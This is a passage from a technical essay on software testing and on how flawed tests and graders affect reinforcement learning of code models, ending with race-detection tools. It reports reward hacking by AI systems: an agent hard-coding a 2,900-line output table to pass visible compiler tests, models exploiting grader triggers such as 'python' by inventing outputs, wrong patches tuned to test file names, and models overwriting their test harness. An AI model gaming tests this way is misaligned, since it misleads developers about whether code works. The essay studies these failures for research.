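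Some errors occur only when several settings have particular values at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a system with 34 on/off switches, which can be set in 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, ways. If every failure depends on at most three switches, the tests only need to include every combination of positions for every three switches. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight combinations for each choice, or 47,872 in all. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers 5,984 of these combinations at once, and 33 well-chosen tests cover them all. Covering every combination for every four switches takes 85 tests.

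Combinatorial testing relies on the hope that failures depend on only a few factors, just as most known concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few memory accesses. The failures that NIST researchers studied involved at most six factors, which is encouraging, but a fault that needs eight particular settings would have only about a 12% chance of showing up in 33 tests. The method also requires a short list of factors with a few values each, so it suits configuration options well but not a program that reads free text.

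Property-based testing, which the QuickCheck tool popularised from 2000, does not require the programmer to supply the exact answer for each test. For a sorting routine, the programmer states that the output must be in order and must contain the same items as the input. The tool then generates random lists, runs the routine on each and checks both properties. When a check fails, the tool removes and simplifies items in the list for as long as the failure persists, so the programmer might see a list of two equal numbers instead of a list of sixty.

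A property-based test can miss bugs if its stated properties are too weak. For example, if a test of a sorting routine checks only that the output is in order, a routine that always returns an empty list passes. The test can also miss bugs if its random inputs rarely include the cases that trigger them. Two random 32-bit integers are equal only about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a routine that mishandles equal items will almost always pass unless the generator is designed to repeat values.

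Fuzzing needs even less from the programmer. A typical fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on the results and records which parts of the code execute. It keeps any input that reaches new code and changes it further. A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs per second and is good at finding crashes, hangs and memory errors, which are bugs in any program. It doesn't detect a wrong return value unless somebody supplies a check. Random changes also rarely satisfy a condition that requires one exact value, such as a four-byte checksum.

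If a trusted reference program exists, its outputs can be used to check other programs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues did this for HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. Their system, EvalPlus, had a language model suggest inputs, mutated them to make many more, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. With about 80 times as many tests, the largest drops in models' scores ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts per problem counted. The researchers also found mistakes in some of the reference solutions.

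Once any of these methods finds a failing input, the tester can save it and run it against every later program, so the suite improves with each error found. A rare schedule is harder to save, because the input does not include the order of the threads' steps. The tester also has to record the schedule and use a controlled scheduler to make the threads follow it again. Even then, a schedule recorded for one program may not fit the next rollout, whose steps are different.

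### Tests written by models

Developers of code models increasingly have models write the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a system that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes several programs and several tests, and CURE runs every program on every test.

Their analysis shows when such tests can be trusted as a group. Let p_u be the chance that a generated test is right. Let p₀₁ be the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is therefore

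$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If μ is positive, enough tests will put the correct program ahead, but if it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more certain. When a wrong program fails only in edge cases, the right tests give the correct program a small lead. Suppose that 80% of the tests are right and the wrong program fails 1% of those. The correct program keeps its lead only if the wrong program passes fewer than 4% of the wrong tests. That may not hold when one model writes both the programs and the tests, because a model that misreads the problem may well produce a wrong program and a wrong test that agree. Butler and Finelli described this independence problem in a different setting.

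CURE gives a test a positive reward only if all the correct programs pass it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs that fail it. Rewarding a test only because correct programs pass it would encourage trivial tests. The trained models wrote correct programs 5.3% more often, and using the model's own tests to pick the best of several programs improved accuracy by 9.0%. But a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's existing tests. If those tests miss an edge case, a program that gets it wrong can still count as correct, and a new test that catches the error then gets no positive reward.

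Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, had a related problem. They trained a small model to write tests and based the reward for each valid test on the share of the program's branches it covered. The model favoured "happy-path" tests, meaning ordinary inputs for which nothing goes wrong. Shi and colleagues then replaced the coverage c in the reward with

$$\frac{e^{\alpha c}-1}{e^{\alpha}-1}$$

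where α sets how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. With α at 3, for example, going from 90% to 100% coverage earns 0.27 instead of 0.10. This encouraged tests of rarely used branches. It can't help with an error like the one in the slot calculation, which has no branch of its own.

Many model-written tests are wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, write tests to reject patches (sets of edits to existing code) known to be wrong. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct patch, 65 rejected it. Some had a wrong import path, and at least one checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running each new test on a trusted solution filters out tests like these. With newer models and this check, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

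A trusted solution can also make tests too narrow. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the reference patches to generate stronger tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they inspected every task before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, which they revised or removed. *TestJack* (2026) notes that without a reference, a model-written test may encode a wrong expectation, so failing it does not prove that the program is wrong.

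### Wrong patches that pass

Bug-fixing tasks for training usually come from public software projects. Each task includes a reported issue, the patch that resolved it, and the tests that came with that patch. Dataset builders typically check that the tests fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward. This check shows that a correct patch can earn the reward, but it doesn't rule out that a wrong patch could earn it too.

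Rajan measured how easily wrong patches pass tests. Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference patch, and asked it to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. A second model wrote small scripts to compare each passing patch's behaviour with the reference patch's. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, the tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a public training set, the tests for between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

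An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for the same 49 tasks because it counted three tasks whose supposed exploits were the correct fix. The 57.8% figure also needs care because a patch can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. The figure falls to 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions. Some of the exploits are blatant, though. For example, one patch to the Django web framework set its security options only for the file names used in the tests.

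The comparison scripts ran each input twice on the reference patch and discarded any input whose result changed. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it also removes inputs whose results depend on the schedule. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how often these suites accept code with race conditions.

Snowflake's larger audit used a similar method and found that 5,351 of 17,861 tasks accepted a wrong patch. A model with access to the tests and the reference patch wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. One task was to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType` in a project, as Python had done. The tests checked only that other code could import something called `EnumType`, so a one-line patch that added the new name as an alias, without renaming anything, passed all 20.

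These audits show what a determined attacker can get past the tests, but ordinary rollouts may be wrong less often. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied patches from a small model's ordinary rollouts on tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were false passes, each confirmed by running a script that exposed broken behaviour. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the leading agents' patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. Rajan found lower rates in data that developers had collected for training. Reviewing models classified 6.9% of 873 patches sampled from one set as wrong, and 2.3% of 384 from another.

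These figures can't be combined because their definitions differ too much. Zhang and colleagues counted patches that broke existing behaviour, while Rajan counted only patches that differed on something the issue described and that a model then judged wrong. Both methods probably miss some errors. Still, a rate somewhere between 2% and 26% is far below the near-certainty that code with a rare race condition will wrongly pass ten test runs.

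### Features tested one at a time

False passes seem to become more common as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that each checked one feature of the specification. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

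In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The code passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A tester using NIST's method would have expected this, since testing features one at a time cannot reveal an error that occurs only when two are used together.

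Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong for the database. The term better fits another case, where the task was to write a C compiler. The agent ran an existing compiler on the visible test programs, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. These models were already trained, but a training reward favours the higher-scoring program in the same way.

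Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch with a different function name failed. Another task described one problem, but its tests covered three.

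The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole collection. OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict and others had tests that were too loose, so a developer can't fix such a collection just by making all the tests stricter or all of them looser.

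Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in training data, where 55% of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejected correct patches. The share was 74% among tasks in their training sample that the model never solved. A task that looks too hard may therefore just have a bad test. Such tasks do little direct harm, because a group of rollouts that all fail gives no training signal.

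Tasks that the model sometimes solves do more damage. In one, the model had to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two used the exact sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test, so the update taught the model to guess the wording.

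### What better tests gained

Cleaning up the tasks seems to help. Snowflake trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed its audit and another on 7,500 that had failed. The first model scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher on held-out problems at all five checkpoints. But tasks failed the audit for many reasons, including tests that were too strict, so the gain does not measure the harm from false passes alone. Zhang and colleagues mainly removed tasks whose tests rejected correct patches. This raised scores on two held-out collections by 2.4 and 2.7 points, averaged over three training runs. Dropping just the tasks that the model never solved produced no such gain.

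The evidence on false passes alone is mixed. Snowflake ran training twice on 4,889 tasks with loose tests, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. The stronger tests gave better held-out scores at every checkpoint. By step 250, the model trained with stronger tests solved 29.0% of the training tasks on every attempt, compared with 40.9% under the original tests. Snowflake concludes that the model had only appeared to master the tasks that made up the difference, though the stronger tests may also have rejected some correct patches. Zhang and colleagues also added tests against false passes but detected no change. A controlled experiment on short Python problems found almost no difference.

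The two larger studies conflict less than they seem to. Snowflake ran each version once, on tasks that all had loose tests, while Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes. The held-out tests also accept wrong patches, so a model could learn to write fewer wrong patches without its score going up.

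## What a model learns when wrong programs pass

How much harm a false pass does in training depends on the other programs in its group.

### Eight attempts at the withdrawal

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the withdrawal task. Two hold the lock across the check and the subtraction, four release it between the two, which causes the race, and two crash on every input. The grader runs each program ten times. If the race appears in one run out of 10,000, all four racy programs will almost certainly pass, so six of the eight get a reward of 1. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

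| Programs | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| Racy | 4 | 1 | +0.58 | +2.31 |
| Broken | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −3.46 |

Training on groups like this makes crashes less likely, which is useful, but it teaches the model nothing about locking because the correct and racy programs get the same reward. The racy programs also get two thirds of the total positive reinforcement because there are twice as many of them as correct ones.

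A grader that caught every race would give the correct programs an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. With the ten-run grader, the group no longer provides a training signal once the model stops writing broken programs, so the model keeps writing programs with the race.

### Errors that strike at random

Much of the theory about faulty graders assumes that the errors are random, as if the grader sometimes flipped a coin instead of reading the test result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the direction of learning then depends on one number, which statisticians call Youden's J:

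$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-fail rate}$$

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs the grader rewards, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct programs it rejects. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that rewards programs at random has a J of 0, and one that rewards wrong programs more often than correct ones has a negative J.

J matters because it is the difference in average reward between a correct program and a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average gap in advantage is J/σ. If w is the share of the model's programs that are wrong and η sets the size of the updates, the simplest version of the model gives

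$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

While the model writes a mixture of correct and wrong programs, everything on the right except J is positive, so w falls if J is positive and rises if J is negative. At J = 0, w changes only by random drift, which comes from the small size of the groups. A smaller positive J slows learning but does not change where it ends. At J = 0.5, by their estimate, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

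Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with unflipped results, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, the only negative value in their results table, it solved 0.16%. At J = 0.3, the model did better when all the errors were false fails (16.0%) than when all were false passes (14.6%).

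The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one by the end, so, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not show that noise leaves the final result unchanged. They had also switched off the optional term that keeps a model near its earlier version. With that term on, their equations predict that the share of wrong programs settles at a level that depends on J, so even random noise would lower final accuracy.

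Studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi support this picture but show that models differ. In one, a grader flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### A positive J can hide the race

In the group of eight, four of the six wrong programs pass and no correct program fails. The false-pass rate is therefore 67% and J is 0.33, so under the random model wrong programs eventually disappear.

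That prediction fails here because it treats all wrong programs as equally likely to pass, whereas the broken programs never pass and the racy ones almost always do. As training removes the broken programs, the racy ones make up a growing share of the wrong programs, so the false-pass rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning. A developer who measured J only once, before training, would therefore forecast the outcome wrongly.

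Their equations also suggest that the race could spread even though the grader treats racy and correct programs alike. When several solutions are correct, the most common one at the start gradually crowds out the others. The same should apply to all the programs this grader accepts, whether racy or correct. If the group's proportions are taken as the model's starting habits and each way of locking is treated as a single solution, the equations predict that the racy share of passing programs rises from 67% to about 86% as broken programs fall from 25% to 1% of the total.

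That figure is only an illustration. A real network does not have a separate parameter for each way of locking, and if the racy programs came in several versions, each rarer than the correct one, the correct one would become more common instead. Still, equal rewards do not necessarily preserve the original mix, and the model's existing tendencies matter a great deal when the grader cannot correct them.

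### Correct programs against racy ones

The distinction that matters is between correct and racy programs, so it helps to calculate J for those and leave out the broken ones. The numbers below are invented to show how J behaves.

A grader that runs each program 100 times catches a race that appears once in 10,000 runs about 1% of the time, so its false-pass rate is 99%. If correct programs never fail, J is +0.01, and training favours the correct version very slightly. Now suppose that the correct version holds its lock for longer, runs more slowly and exceeds a time limit in 2% of gradings, while the racy version never does. Then

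$$J = 1 - 0.99 - 0.02 = -0.01$$

and training favours the race. The sign depends on the time limit being harder on correct programs. If both versions timed out equally often, J would stay slightly positive.

With σ at 0.43, the gap in advantage between correct and racy programs would be about 0.02, compared with 2.3 between passing and broken programs in the group of eight. Chance or differences in program length or style could easily outweigh such a small gap.

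The cause of the timeouts determines whether more runs help. If the timeout rate stays at 2% per grading regardless of the number of runs, J becomes positive at a little over 200 runs per program. If each run has its own 1-in-5,000 chance of a timeout, more runs do not help, because correct programs then fail more often than racy ones.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the grader errs can in principle correct the bias. One method subtracts the false-pass rate from each reward and divides the result by J, which makes the average reward right for both correct and wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi note that this method becomes noisy as J shrinks.

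Correcting the reward for false passes makes it noisy. If wrong programs pass 99% of the time and correct programs always pass, the correction gives +1 for a pass and −99 for a failure. Racy programs then average 0 and correct ones average 1, as intended. But 92% of groups of eight racy programs contain no failure, so the correction has nothing to penalize in them. A program that crashes every time would also get −99, because the method assumes that all wrong programs are equally likely to pass.

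Another method needs only the false-fail rate, which a developer can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. In one of the maths studies that Gupta and Joshi review, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The method could reduce the harm from timeouts, but it would not help with programs that passed despite containing races. The survey also reports that the method failed when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. It adds that researchers have tested neither method on false passes that a model can learn to trigger.

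### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verification errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while a systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its format, so a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

The experiment used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a computer can always check. Two models trained for 500 steps each, with four rollouts per problem and a grader deliberately given specific errors. Both started at about 20% correct. The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved on the first attempt after training.

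| Errors in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

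Systematic false fails did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic false passes were much worse, but the harm depended on the trigger, the word or phrase that made the grader pass a wrong answer. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Training stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. With "python", the model wrote Python code, invented its output and gave that as the answer. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how answers with and without the trigger scored on the same question under a perfect grader. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word trigger. Triggers that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common at the start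 of training, but usually faded away if they were rare. One of the common ones, "reason step by", led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

The grader's initial error rate did not predict how well the models ended up. A grader that accepted slightly wrong answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low, accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed both. Yet the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because training pushed them steadily in one direction.

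Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers less reliable. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all, and training was almost as good as with a perfect grader. Models seem to abandon a shortcut when solving the task properly earns more reward.

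A rare race produces false passes far more reliably than that. A program that fails once in 10,000 runs passes 99.9% of ten-run gradings, so its false pass is nearly constant even though each result depends partly on chance in the scheduler. This is an inference from arithmetic to concurrent code, which the experiment did not test. It suggests that theories of random noise don't fit rare races, because the errors depend on how the program uses its locks, which the model controls.

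### Errors that a whole group shares

If errors within a group were independent, some would cancel out. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths questions, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between grading errors in the same group was 0.53. For estimating the grader's error rate, a group of eight then provides about as much information as

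$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

Xin points out that part of the correlation may reflect question difficulty, since a model that gets a question wrong eight times gives the grader eight chances to make the same kind of mistake. The graders also compared answers with a key rather than running code. I still expect races to cluster in much the same way, or more so, because all the rollouts for a task come from one model and face the same tests on similar machines.

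Correlated reward errors aren't always worse for training than independent ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of normal, while flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors from races fit neither case, because they fall only on the racy programs in a group.

### When the race pays better

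In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit grading errors matters more than how often those errors occur. Random errors mostly slow training. False passes that a model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that a model can't exploit tend to reduce accuracy somewhat or have only a limited effect.

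The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Models also differ in whether they find an exploit. In one study, eight models could overwrite the program that tested their answers, but only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

It is unclear where races fit in this scheme. The word "python" earned rewards for otherwise hopeless answers, but a race doesn't make a failing program pass. A racy program must still compile and handle ordinary inputs, and a correct program earns the same reward, so a model that can write either equally well gains nothing by writing the racy one.

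But correct locking is often harder to write. In the repaired withdrawal, the program must release the lock before it returns a refusal. If the model omits that line, the next withdrawal waits forever and the test fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the model's attempts to hold the lock throughout contain such a mistake, while its attempts to release the lock early always run. The safer approach then earns a reward 70% of the time and the racy one 99.9% of the time. Training therefore favours early release, although a careful version of the safer approach would score just as well.

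Releasing the lock early is an ordinary mistake that a model may make from the start of training, so it wouldn't need to discover the exploit. The exploit's advantage would shrink as the model got better at writing the safer version, but training might never get that far, because each update makes the model less likely to try that version.

### An experiment with leaky tests

The best direct evidence on ordinary false passes is more reassuring. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, while the other used roughly a hundred extra tests per task from the EvalPlus project. Everything else was the same, and Zhang chose the main analysis before collecting the data.

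The first model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 400 steps in each of five runs per test suite. It earned 8.37 points more reward during training with the original tests than with the extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the stronger kind of tests, the versions trained on the two suites differed by 0.20 points. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

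Some of the extra reward went to correct code, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% of them truly wrong. The figure was 68.8% in an earlier version of the audit, but it fell as more failures turned out not to be the programs' fault. For two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, the figures were 45.4% and 62.8%, though the Llama audit was the least thorough.

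The false passes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model to see which tasks let wrong programs through. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false passes.

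The share of rewarded programs that were false passes rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Training could easily have amplified these errors, because in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false pass, so wrong code got all of the positive advantage. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded these existing errors and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

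Zhang also trained the other two models for longer, running each for 800 steps three times with each test suite, and found no growth in the share of groups where only false passes earned a reward. This result is fairly firm for DeepSeek-Coder but less certain for Llama, where the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points nearly two thirds of the time.

On the held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the first model did 1.60 points worse after training with the original tests, but DeepSeek-Coder did 1.39 points better. Five tasks accounted for most of the first model's loss, so this is weak evidence for or against the idea that training with leaky tests harms a model.

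### Why concurrency may be different

The MBPP result gives some reason to expect that a model trained with ordinary tests would keep its existing locking mistakes but not develop many new ones. Like the errors in the MBPP experiment, locking mistakes are persistent false passes that a model can produce before any reinforcement learning. The experiment also shows that training can improve a model overall even while rewarding some wrong programs.

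However, most of the rewarded programs in that experiment were right, and most tasks had no measured leak, so the model got plenty of accurate feedback on the same kind of code. But when races rarely occur during testing, almost every racy program passes on almost every task that involves locks. Accurate feedback on sorting or string handling might help the model reason more carefully, but it doesn't directly teach it where to release a lock.

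The nearest equivalent to hard-to-verify code in MBPP is the set of tasks where most passing programs were false passes, and there the experiment could not have detected much harm. The untrained model had no correct solution for 17 of the 20 held-out tasks in this group, so its performance could hardly get worse. Training also helped only modestly. Both versions gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, which left little improvement for false passes to reduce. The experiment also used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions, rather than large models changing shared state across several files.

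The choice of held-out tests matters even more. Zhang could measure the effect of the weak training tests because the held-out tests caught errors they missed. For concurrent code, a developer might use ordinary test runs for both training and evaluation, and both would miss the same races. A model could then get much worse at locking without its score dropping. A fair version of the experiment would train one model with ordinary runs and another with a tool that searches schedules, then score both with such a tool.

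A tool like that might not have to catch every race to change what the model learns. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to make the stalled training runs merely slow, although the "python" runs needed it on every second step to avoid collapse. In the invented example where the safer locking style passes 70% of the time, the racy style loses its advantage once the grader catches more than 30% of the races. Reaching that rate with ordinary testing would mean running each program about 3,600 times.

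## Tools that search thread schedules, and what they cost as graders

Some testing tools control the thread schedule and can expose a rare race in a few runs. Others monitor an ordinary run for unsynchronised memory accesses. A grader could use either kind, but they differ in which errors they find, how much computing time they need, and how easily a model could pass them without writing a useful concurrent program.

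### Data-race detectors

A data-race detector checks whether synchronisation forces an order on conflicting accesses to the same memory. Many detectors, including Google's ThreadSanitizer for C, C++ and Go, rely on a relation called happens-before. One step happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread, or if synchronisation links the two, such as when one thread releases a lock and another then takes it. Two conflicting accesses form a data race if neither happens before the other.

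Detectors track this order with vector clocks. Each thread has a list of numbers, one per thread, that records how much of each thread's work comes before its own next step. When a thread releases a lock, the detector copies the thread's list to the lock and then adds 1 to the thread's own entry. When a thread takes the lock, the detector sets each number in the thread's list to the larger of that number and the lock's. The table follows the schedule in which both withdrawals of 80 succeed.

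| Step, under the lock | Thread's clock (A, B) | Copied to the lock |
|---|---|---|
| A reads 100 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B reads 100 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A subtracts 80 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B subtracts 80 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

A's own entry was 2 when it subtracted. B's entry for A was also 2 when B subtracted, so A's write happened before B's. The other pairs are ordered too, so the detector reports nothing, even though the bank has paid out 160. If A had subtracted without taking the lock, its clock would have been (2, 0). Its entry for B, 0, would have been lower than B's own entry when B read the balance, which was 1, so the detector would have reported a data race.

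A detector can find a data race even in a run that gives the right answer, which makes each run far more informative than an ordinary test. But it can miss a race if the threads happen to run in a certain order. Suppose thread A changes a variable without a lock, then takes and releases lock m for another purpose, while thread B takes and releases m, then changes the same variable. If A takes m first, the lock orders the two changes, and the detector misses the race.

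Programs typically run 5 to 15 times slower under ThreadSanitizer, which is acceptable for a grader that needs only a few runs. But the simplest way to remove data races is to lock each access separately, as the faulty withdrawal does, so training against a race detector alone might encourage that mistake.

### Controlled schedulers

A controlled scheduler lets one thread run at a time and chooses which goes next. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Java. The tool adds an extra lock around every operation that threads use to synchronise. It keeps these locks closed and opens one at a time to let the chosen thread continue. It also saves its choices, so a developer can replay a failing schedule.

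Fray normally switches threads only at synchronisation operations. Li and colleagues prove that this is enough to reproduce any failed check or deadlock in a program without data races, provided that timing and other outside influences don't change the program's behaviour. Between two such operations, a thread's steps don't affect the other threads, so moving them earlier or later leaves the result unchanged. The proof doesn't cover programs with data races, so developers should run a data-race detector first.

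In the faulty withdrawal code, a controlled scheduler can pause A after its check, let B finish, and then resume A, which leaves the balance at −60. But the program doesn't crash or hang, so the tool counts the run as successful unless somebody has written an assertion, a statement that must be true when the program reaches it. Here it should state that payouts never exceed 100. Checking that the balance never goes below zero would be weaker, because a program could reset negative balances to zero and still pay out 160. The test should also require one withdrawal to succeed, or a program that refuses every withdrawal would pass.

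Detecting a deadlock doesn't require an assertion. The scheduler reports one as soon as no thread can continue, so the grader doesn't have to infer it from a timeout.

Microsoft's CHESS does the same job for Windows programs by intercepting their calls to the system's threading functions. It first tries schedules with few preemptions, which are forced switches away from a thread that could have continued. The withdrawal error needs only one preemption. A program with 1,000 steps has about 1,000 places for one preemption but nearly 500,000 pairs of places for two, so the search soon takes much longer as more preemptions are allowed. Coyote, another Microsoft tool, replaces the task operations in C# programs with versions it can control. According to Li and colleagues, it doesn't control programs that use threads directly.

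Li and colleagues compared Fray with Java PathFinder and a Linux tool that randomises thread priorities, using 53 Java programs with known bugs. They gave each tool up to ten minutes per program and chose schedules at random. Fray found 46 of the bugs, Java PathFinder 27, and the Linux tool 26. Six of the seven bugs Fray missed were data races. On the 28 programs where they could measure the slowdown, the median was 3.2 times with Fray and 31.5 times with Java PathFinder.

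They then ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from three mature Java projects and found 18 bugs. With Fray's default search method, 363 of the tests failed, but 204 of those failures came from waits with a time limit. Fray lets such a wait end at any moment. This is legitimate because a machine can always be slow, but a grader that counted these failures might reject programs that would almost never fail in practice. Fray also skips sleep instructions, so a model couldn't hide a race by adding a delay.

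### A guaranteed chance of finding the bug

The simplest search picks a thread at random at every switch point. If the withdrawal has four steps, this finds the error half the time, because the error occurs whenever the second thread checks the balance right after the first. Random picks work badly when one thread has to stay ahead for a while. If an error appears only when one thread finishes 20 steps before the other starts, picking between the two at random at each step produces it about once in a million runs.

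Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, introduced a method that makes far fewer random choices, called probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT). For a program with n threads that execute k steps in total, it works like this:

1. Give each thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
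3. Always run the highest-priority thread that can continue. When it reaches a change point, move it below all the starting priorities.

The number d is the bug depth the tester wants to search for. A bug's depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee the bug. The 20-step error has depth 1, and PCT finds it half the time, when the thread that must go first gets the higher priority. The withdrawal error has depth 2, because each thread has to check the balance before the other subtracts. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) counts events instead of constraints, so an error that needs one step to come before another has depth 2 there and depth 1 here.

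Burckhardt and colleagues prove that each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

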